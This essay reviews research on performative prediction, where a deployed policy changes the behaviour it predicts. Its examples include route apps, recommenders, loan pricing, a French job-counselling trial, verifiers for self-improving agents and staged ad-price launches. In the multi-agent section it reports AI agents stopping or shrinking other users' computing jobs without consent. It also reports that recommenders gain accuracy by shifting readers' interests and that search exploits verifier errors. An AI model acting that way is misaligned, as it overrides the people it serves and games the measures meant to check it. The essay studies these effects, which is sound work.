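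The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a reader an article increased that reader's interest in the topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Recommenders trained with the population method became accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. The simulated audience usually ended up with only one type of reader.

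When Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy, the population method caused less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity to cause shift. This is relevant evidence, but accuracy is an awkward measure of ability here because a recommender becomes more accurate when it drives away its less predictable readers. The researchers also built the shift into the simulation, so it cannot show how easily real readers change.

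Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of an improved environment went to a different learner. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A recommender that exploits such a shift predicts clicks better in use than expected from the logs, but as with the radiotherapy model, a better score does not mean that people are better off.

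### Can a better policy do worse?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make a stronger claim. They argue that the harder a policy exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people and systems adapt and make those patterns obsolete, and that the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. They call a family of policies self-undermining at some point if the small change that most improves performance on historical data reduces performance in use. In symbols, with θ for the policy's adjustable parameters and J for its performance,

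∇J_train(θ) · ∇J_deploy(θ) < 0

The route app can have this property. Suppose all its users start on road A, and each better version of the app recognises, for a larger share of them, that road B is faster. The app becomes more capable in a narrow sense, since it takes the logged journey times as given. The table shows the average saving per user, in minutes.

| Share of users moved to B | Saving forecast from the logs | Actual saving, 100 users | Actual saving, 400 users |
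|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 12 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

With 400 users, improvements help until the app moves about 58% of them. After that, each version looks better on the logs but performs worse on the road than the one before. With 150 users or fewer, a version that looks better on the logs always performs better on the road too. The same increase in capability can therefore help or harm, depending on reach. Even in the worst case in the table, users are better off than they were without the app, so a self-undermining policy can still improve on the old one.

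Trivedi and colleagues also prove a proposition about when the property holds. They divide the effect of a small change in a policy into two parts:

change in performance = direct effect, with others' behaviour fixed + effect of others' adaptation

Suppose an improvement's direct effect is positive, but others respond smoothly and in their own best interest, and their adaptation harms the policy. If they adapt enough, the harm outweighs the direct effect and performance falls. For example, if the improvement would raise performance by 10 with everyone else's behaviour fixed, but their reaction lowers it by 15, performance falls by 5.

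The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If the reaction reduces the improvement by 4 instead of 15, the improvement is still 6, so the better policy remains better even though the gap between forecast and result has grown. If the reaction helps, the improvement is more than 10. Capability does not appear in the proposition, which does not imply that a more capable policy will provoke a larger or more harmful reaction. Trivedi and colleagues argue for that link separately, reasoning that deeper exploitation gives others stronger incentives to adapt. The proposition shows that a reversal is possible, but how often one happens has to be measured.

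The cited examples support only a weaker claim, that people adapt to tools. In these studies, people who relied on satellite navigation formed poorer mental maps, and people with spell-checkers paid less attention to spelling. The studies do not compare weaker and stronger versions of a tool, and satellite navigation works just as well for a driver with a poor sense of direction.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

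AI agents acting for different users now share resources, much as the drivers share road B. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how giving each user a separate agent affects the group's results. They compared a coordinator, which is a single agent serving all the users, with a team of separate agents that could message each other and with separate agents that had no direct way to communicate.

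In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, the team 30%, and the agents without messages 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

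Teams also did worse than coordinators in the other settings. When four users wanted software changes merged before a deadline, teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value and coordinators more than 90%. When a group placed a shared food order or booked a trip, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team. In a simulated clinic where patients' details arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents gave urgent patients a timely appointment and rebooked any patients displaced in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator.

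A developer who tested such an agent with one user at a time would miss these failures. In the computing example, teams of 8 or 16 agents did worse than an agent serving a single user with no competition for the budget. But the comparison with the coordinator does not isolate the effect of agents reacting to each other, because the coordinator also sees every request in one place.

The results do not show that better models lose more by working separately. If we rank the models by the coordinator's score in the clinic, the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the largest gap, at 36 percentage points. But the gap was 14 points for Opus 5, which ranked second, 25 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which ranked below Opus 5, and 15 for Sonnet 5, which ranked last.

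Much of the loss was also avoidable. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents clearer instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the computing setting, teams of four or eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. Users who choose their agents independently may have no such leader, but these results suggest that the rules of a shared system affect the outcome as much as the number of agents does.

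### When the response stays small or helps

Many policies reach too few people for the shift to matter. A route app with ten users barely changes the traffic, however good it is. Competition can also keep a policy's reach small, and it limits what a single firm gains by steering people. It protects less when competitors buy the same software or train on the same records, because their small changes then add up.

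Other people's adaptation can also help. After the app moves 400 drivers to road B, the 300 already there face a 34-minute journey, while road A takes only 22 minutes. If 200 of them switch to A, both roads take 30 minutes, and the app's users save 8 minutes instead of 4. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of a likely collision. Its designers want drivers to brake and prevent the collision, which makes the prediction wrong.

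A capable policy might also predict the response and allow for it. The route app needs only an estimate of how much each extra car slows each road. The logs may contain this information, because traffic varies. If road A takes 36 minutes on days with 650 cars and 40 minutes on days with 750, each extra car adds 0.04 minutes. With such estimates, the app can move 200 drivers instead of 400.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that past data cannot show how people will behave in the unprecedented situations a new system creates, that people may react to the prediction itself, and that there are too many people, institutions and algorithms to model them all. They add that people in an open society are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, even if a system could predict their reactions perfectly.

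These limits are more serious in some cases than in others. The app does not have to model each driver, because only the number of cars on each road matters. The argument about published election polls also showed that a reaction to a forecast does not necessarily make forecasting impossible. The point about new situations is harder to answer. If rivals stop undercutting each other a year after adopting new software, earlier records contain no examples of that behavior, so even a more capable policy cannot learn about it from them. The point about people's say in decisions concerns what a policy should be allowed to do more than how well it will perform, although people who regard a policy as illegitimate may resist it.

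The app also has to give different advice to drivers in the same position, since sending all 400 the same way recreates the problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests that such differences can matter a great deal. In its experiment, groups of nine AI agents shared resources that could complete eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when every agent in a group received the same number in its instructions, and 7.3 when each agent received a different number. The total number of requests for the most popular resource hardly changed, but the agents spread them much better within each group. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received, so giving its agents different numbers did not help.

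Even if a policy predicts the response correctly, an evaluation based on the logs may score it lower for doing so. The app that moves 200 drivers has a forecast average journey of 32.0 minutes, and the app that moves 400 has one of 29.6. An analyst who ignores the response will choose the second app, although the first gets people to work sooner.

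## What can be learned about the response before full deployment

The route app can estimate how much each extra car slows a road because traffic varies from day to day. Logs from a policy that has always run the same way often lack such variation, and then very different responses fit them equally well. Under model 0, the biased coins produce the same records whether forecasts are self-fulfilling or self-defeating. To tell such responses apart, an analyst needs records of similar people or similar populations that faced different decisions.

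### When past predictions reveal their own effect

Suppose a bank predicts each applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants more interest, which makes default more likely. Let *x* be an applicant's debt as a share of income and *ŷ* be the bank's prediction, and suppose the true risk is 0.2*x* + 0.5*ŷ*. The bank currently predicts *ŷ* = 0.4*x*. Applicants whose debts equal half their income therefore get a prediction of 20%, and 20% of them default. The bank wants to know how many of these applicants would default if it predicted 10% and charged them accordingly.

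The default rate would be 15%, but two other explanations fit the records equally well. If predictions had no effect and the risk were 0.4*x*, the rate would stay at 20%. If the risk always equalled the prediction, the default rate would fall to 10%. We can't tell from the records which explanation is right because applicants with the same debts always got the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. If a predictor is deterministic, meaning that the same features always lead to the same prediction, analysts can't learn from its logs how predictions affect outcomes without making further assumptions.

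The bank can measure how its predictions affect defaults by varying them at random. Suppose it adds or subtracts 5 percentage points at random, so that applicants with an original prediction of 20% get either 15% or 25%, and their default rates are 17.5% and 22.5% respectively. A 10-point difference in the prediction therefore changes the risk by 5 points. To forecast the default rate at a prediction of 10%, the analyst still has to assume that the effect is linear, since these applicants never got a prediction below 15%.

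Cutoffs can also help measure the effect of a prediction. Suppose the bank uses only two predictions, 10% for applicants with *x* below 0.5 and 30% for the rest. Applicants just below and just above the cutoff are almost identical, but 15% of the first group default and 25% of the second. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, the higher prediction raises the default rate there by 10 percentage points. Applying this result to people far from the cutoff also requires assuming that predictions affect everyone equally.

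Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that an analyst can identify a predictor's effect when the predictor is unnecessarily complicated. If the bank predicts 0.4*x*², the default rate is 0.2*x* + 0.2*x*². An analyst who knows that debt itself has a straight-line effect can attribute the curve to the predictions. This is much riskier than randomizing, because if debt itself has a curved effect, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the predictions.

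To test these ideas, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fitted an income predictor to US census records and generated new outcomes with a formula in which the prediction affected the result. They then trained a second model on 200,000 of these records, with the first model's predictions as an extra input, and tested it on data produced under a very different predictor. When the original predictor was deterministic and simple, including its predictions made the forecasts worse than leaving them out. When the researchers added even a little noise to the predictions, made the predictor more complicated, or rounded its output, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. With only 5,000 records, however, the errors grew and became more variable as the new predictor moved further from the old one. The researchers therefore advise organizations to change their models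 gradually and to log every prediction.

The researchers wrote the response into their data, so the experiment tests the statistical method, not how strongly real people react. The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features, which rules out gaming, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. The bank can learn how cheaper loans affect individual applicants by cutting interest rates for a few chosen at random. But if it cuts rates for everyone, borrowers may bid up house prices and need larger loans, and comparing individual applicants would not show this effect.

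### A French trial that varied the treated share

An experimenter can measure effects like these by treating different shares of people in different towns. The experimenter can then compare untreated people in a town where many others are treated with untreated people in a town where nobody is.

France did this with a programme for unemployed graduates. Private agencies gave each participant a caseworker, who was meant to see them every week, and received their full fee only if the person found a lasting job and was still employed six months later. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether participants found work at other people's expense. (A journal published the final version in 2013.)

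The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly chose one area where the agencies would offer help to none of the eligible job seekers, and one each for a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them. They then randomly selected who would get an offer within each area. Eligible people were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work or underemployed for six months or more. Only 35% of those who got an offer accepted it, partly because many had already found work. The main results therefore concern the 11,806 survey respondents who did not report having a job at the start.

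After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same areas. Researchers running a standard trial would have reported this difference as the programme's benefit. But people without an offer in those areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme. People with an offer were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

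The researchers also estimated the effect on people who took up the offer. For every 1,000 people counselled, 36 more had a long-term job after eight months. But the same areas had about 2,300 untreated people for every 1,000 counselled, and 48 of them missed out on a job as a result. The apparent net loss of 12 jobs is well within the margin of error. Comparing people only within treated areas would have produced an estimate of 57 jobs gained.

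Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies, people who were not offered counselling in the most competitive markets were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in similar areas without the programme. By twelve months, the gap between people who were and were not offered counselling in treated areas had disappeared. Counselling had helped some people find work sooner but not given them a lasting advantage.

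The evidence for displacement is weaker than one might expect from the design. The estimated loss of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Displacement also appeared mainly among men, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. They varied the treated share to test whether displacement grew with it, but could not establish that it did. Eligible graduates made up on average only 19% of the young people looking for the same kinds of job. Raising the share of graduates with an offer from a quarter to three quarters therefore raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer only from about 5% to 14%.

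The trial can't show what a programme for every young job seeker would do, because it tested only a narrow range of coverage across the whole market. The share of eligible graduates who got an offer varied from 0 to 100% between areas, but even where all of them got one, more than four fifths of their young competitors did not.

Some responses are also too slow for a short trial to detect. Counselling displaces other job seekers if employers don't create enough extra jobs for the better-prepared applicants, but employers who find it easier to fill vacancies might eventually create more. With a pricing algorithm, the delay can hide harm instead of a benefit, as it did at the German petrol stations.

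Effects can also cross between areas. If counselled graduates take jobs in a neighbouring area without the programme, they lower employment in the comparison group, and the trial understates displacement. Crépon and colleagues had some reason to think this problem was small. Only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, and the results did not change when the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas adjoin, was left out. A national ad market can't be divided into separate areas like this, because the same advertisers buy space everywhere.

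### Changing the policy slightly for everyone

An organization that cannot divide its market can still vary its policy over time. If people affect one another only through prices, it can also use small random price changes. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) presents a method that makes small changes to the policy and does not need a theory of how people respond. It uses current data to estimate the loss if the population stays the same, and compares deployments of similar policies to estimate the additional effect of the response.

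In the coin example with ε = 0.2, retraining gets stuck at model 0.25 because no other model has a lower loss on the data collected under it. If the forecaster deploys model 0.26 for a while, the coins become slightly more biased, and the loss of model 0.25 falls from 0.1875 to 0.1865. The forecaster learns from this that bolder forecasts make the coins easier to predict. But the difference is so small that the forecaster needs about 375,000 tosses under each model to get a standard error half as large.

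The comparison also fails if the coins change for another reason. If the mark's own influence, μ, rises from 0.200 to 0.202 between the two deployments, the loss falls by the same 0.001 even if forecasts have no effect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) develops a theory for this common situation, in which the data respond to the model and also drift on their own. A larger sample doesn't separate the two causes, but switching back and forth several times can, provided the population responds quickly and returns to its old behaviour each time.

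### Proposed updates to AI agents

Some AI agents now improve themselves by proposing changes to their own policies. A verifier, usually an automatic test that takes little compute, scores each proposed update, and the highest-scoring one replaces the current policy. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies how often an update that scores better on the verifier performs worse in use.

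An update's effect can be calculated at three levels of response. For example, suppose an update makes a self-driving car change lanes more readily. At the direct level, the rest of the traffic moves as it did under the old policy. At the actor level, the surroundings respond, for instance when a nearby car brakes. At the strategic level, other drivers also learn how the car behaves and adopt new habits. Ordinary off-policy evaluation estimates the effect at the direct level, and the other levels add parts of the response term.

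A verifier can be accurate on average and still be wrong about every update that an agent proposes. For example, a verifier might score 101 policies whose true values are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and get them all right except that it swaps the values of the 0.50 and 0.51 policies. Its average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent always proposes replacing the 0.51 policy with the 0.50 policy, the verifier approves a harmful change every time. Wang and colleagues prove that such cases exist however small the average error is. This example is contrived, and each mistake lowers the true value by only 0.01. But a search for high scores tends to find the policies that a verifier overrates, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the proposed updates.

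A limit on the verifier's largest error is the more useful guarantee. If the verifier never misjudges a policy's value in use by more than 0.02, it can get the direction of an update wrong only when the true change is 0.04 or less. This limit is hard to establish because it has to account for the response to the policy.

In simulations of Leduc poker, a simplified two-player card game, Wang and colleagues found that 2.5% of the updates the verifier scored as improvements made the agent worse after one step of adaptation, and 51.7% did after eight steps. A test that stopped after one step would have approved many updates that later became harmful. Poker is an unfavourable case, however, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who adapts well always does harm.

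A broader test covered 90 decisions, 30 each in Leduc, Kuhn (an even simpler poker game), and Melting Pot (a collection of simulated social situations). The options included keeping the old policy. In 51 of the decisions, none of the options that the verifier ranked best was among the best after deployment.

### Choosing which updates to test

Testing every update realistically would take a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues propose a method, PIVOT-KG, for choosing which to test. It uses a separate set of past updates, each with both a verifier score and a realistic result, to estimate how far the verifier is usually off and whether its errors on different updates tend to be correlated. It then calculates which test is expected to improve the decision most for the resources it uses, runs that test, revises its estimates and repeats until the budget runs out. Each test runs the old and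 new policies from the same starting point with the same random events, which removes much of the noise.

Suppose the verifier predicts gains of 10, 9 and 2 for three updates, and its typical error is 3. Testing the third is probably a waste, since it is unlikely to be the best. Testing either of the other two could easily change which update is chosen.

The researchers compared PIVOT-KG with choosing tests at random by measuring regret, the difference in value between the best available option and the one chosen. The table shows the main comparison in each simulation. HighwayEnv simulates a motorway where other cars react.

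| Simulation | Tests allowed | Regret with random tests | Regret with PIVOT-KG | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| HighwayEnv, first version | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
| HighwayEnv, repeat | 2 | 0.0254 | 0.0261 | −0.0006 (−0.0143 to 0.0145) |
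| HighwayEnv, redesigned | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

PIVOT-KG clearly helped in Leduc and in the redesigned highway test, which had eight possible updates. The difference in Kuhn was tiny, and the results for Melting Pot, the first two highway tests and MetaDrive (another driving simulator) are too uncertain to show which method was better. PIVOT-KG did worse in some secondary comparisons, such as Melting Pot with a short response and five tests, where its regret was 1.610, compared with 1.035 for random testing.

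The weak results seem to come from noisy tests rather than poor targeting. In 97% of the 90 decisions, PIVOT-KG tested at least one of the updates that mattered most. But under its model's assumptions, the noise in a test was on average about 14 times the gap between the verifier's two top-ranked updates, so a test could do little to distinguish them.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, where a "realistic" test only requires another run with the response switched on. Outside a simulator, someone has to deploy the update and wait for others to adapt, which may take months per test. PIVOT-KG can reduce the number of these tests, but it has to be calibrated on records from earlier deployments that provoked similar responses.

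### How far to trust simulated people

An organization could avoid those deployments if it could simulate the people who respond. Researchers now often use language models for this, asking them to answer or act as participants would. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reviewed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 with the effects measured in people.

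A high correlation between predicted and actual effects does not show that the predicted sizes are right, since the correlation would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice its true size. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared simulated participants with published human results and found that they sometimes reproduced the direction of an effect but reproduced its size much less reliably. The best combination of model and instructions also differed between cognition, strategic interaction and social psychology, so success in one area did not guarantee success in another.

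Which policy is best often depends on the size of the response. In the earlier lender example, applicants can profitably raise their credit scores by up to 20 points. A simulation in which they raise them by only up to 10 points correctly predicts that people will game the rule, but its results favour a cutoff of 70, with a predicted profit of £40,000. The simulation misses another 100 applicants who will reach that cutoff and default, so the lender actually earns £10,000. A cutoff of 80 would have earned it £40,000.

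Simulated agents that match old data more closely will not necessarily predict responses to a new policy better, because, as *General Social Agents* (2025) warns, anyone who tries enough prompts can almost always find one that reproduces a given set of human responses. That paper instead writes a theory of behaviour into the agents' instructions, tunes the mixture of agents on human data and tests it in new settings, where it improves predictions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) collects responses from simulated participants one at a time and analyses them with the original study's statistical methods, instead of asking the model what the study found. Both precautions are sensible, but their value is limited by the quality of the human data available for comparison.

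For most policies in this field, those data are scarce. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) observes that most successful checks of simulations involve written answers to fixed questions in structured settings. It argues for checking simulations of interacting people against human group experiments that were not used to build them. This test is much harder because small errors in each step can add up, for example when a rival spends a year reacting to prices that have already reacted to its own. Where no human benchmark exists, the paper recommends treating simulated results as hypotheses to test on small human samples.

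Simulation is more convincing when the agents that will respond are language models, because a developer can then use the actual models, as in the experiments with GPT-4 pricing agents. But the developer still has to guess what instructions other users will give, and in those experiments a modest change in the prompt changed prices noticeably.

### From good logs to a staged launch

If neither logs nor simulations can establish the response, a company can launch in stages. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, develop such a plan for floors, the minimum prices that a platform accepts for ad space. They compared 18 new rules with the existing floors, using public logs of 53 million opportunities to show an ad. For each logged sale whose winning bid would have met the new floor, they counted the old payment or the new floor, whichever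 was higher.

The best rule raised revenue per opportunity by 47.7% in this calculation. The same rule, without any adjustment, also came first in a later set of logs, with a gain of 43.9%. Both figures assume that advertisers would have made the same bids.

That assumption is especially doubtful for this rule. It raises a low floor to a fixed higher level, but only when the bid is at least 100 price units above the old floor. Suppose the old floor is 20 and the higher level is 80. An advertiser who bids 150 and used to pay 50 now pays 80. By bidding 119 instead, the advertiser would keep the floor at 20 and pay 50 again. The whole gain comes from charging advertisers more for ads they already buy, which gives them a reason to look for such savings. A second set of logs recorded under the old floors can't show whether advertisers would do this.

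Shekhar and Howard calculate how large the reaction would have to be to cancel the gain. If the old rule earns 100, the new one earns 147.7 before any reaction, so a loss of 32.3% would bring it back to 100. This figure is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't a forecast, so someone who knows the market has to judge whether a loss that large is plausible.

The procedure then recommends one of four actions: launch the policy, test it online, hold it back or redesign it. A policy must pass a separate check for each kind of evidence, and a high score on one cannot make up for failing another. Logs cannot support every check, so the procedure never recommends a launch from logs alone. Here the new floors passed every check that logs could support, but nobody had measured advertisers' reactions, so the procedure recommended an online test. Five simpler procedures, each based on only part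 of the evidence, chose the same floors and would have launched them at once.

In the proposed test, the platform first keeps the old floors for one to two weeks but records what the new rule would have done, a practice called shadow logging. This can reveal missing data and software faults, but not how advertisers would react, because they still face the old floors. For the next two to four weeks, the platform runs a switchback, alternating between old and new floors by the hour on each ad exchange, and checks sales, clicks and other measures every day. If these measures do not worsen, it gradually extends the new floors to more of the market.

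Hourly switching puts whole groups of auctions under the same rule, which reduces interference between them but doesn't remove it, because an advertiser who spends more of the day's budget during an hour with high floors has less left for the next. An advertiser who faces the new floors for only part of a month also has less reason to develop a new bidding strategy than one who faces them permanently. Shekhar and Howard have not run the online stages, so how well the plan would work is unknown.

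A gradual extension works best when people respond quickly. If the route app moves 100 more drivers to road B each week, the average journey falls from 34.4 minutes to 31.6, 30.0 and 29.6, then rises to 30.4. The operator can see that 400 drivers is too many and go back to 300.

The early stages can be misleading if a response begins only when the deployment reaches a certain size. The shop's rival, for example, puts up with losing £2,000 a month but buys its own pricing software when the loss reaches £20,000. It would therefore not react to a trial of the better software on a tenth of the shop's products.

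### When a deployment cannot be undone

Staged launches and switchbacks also assume that an organization can reverse a new policy's effects by restoring the old one, but some effects may persist. Rivals who have learned not to undercut each other may keep their prices high after one of them removes its pricing software. An employer who has stopped trusting cover letters may not trust them again when applicants go back to writing their own.

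A switchback also fails for the robot with wearing motors. Running earns more than walking at every stage of wear, but the damage from running lowers the returns from both, so a comparison of alternate days misses that damage. Daily checks would detect the decline only after the motors had worn down.

Testing itself then causes lasting losses. A new robot that runs for one day earns 2 more than it would by walking, but loses 0.4 on every following day of walking. Over a 20-day working life, the test reduces its total earnings by 5.6. An operator with 1,000 identical robots can easily sacrifice one by running it until it wears out, then use the result for the other 999. Separate towns can serve the same purpose for a job programme. A policy that sets prices for a whole national market can't be tested on a separate copy of that market, and if its effects last, even a small trial changes the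 market that the full policy will enter.
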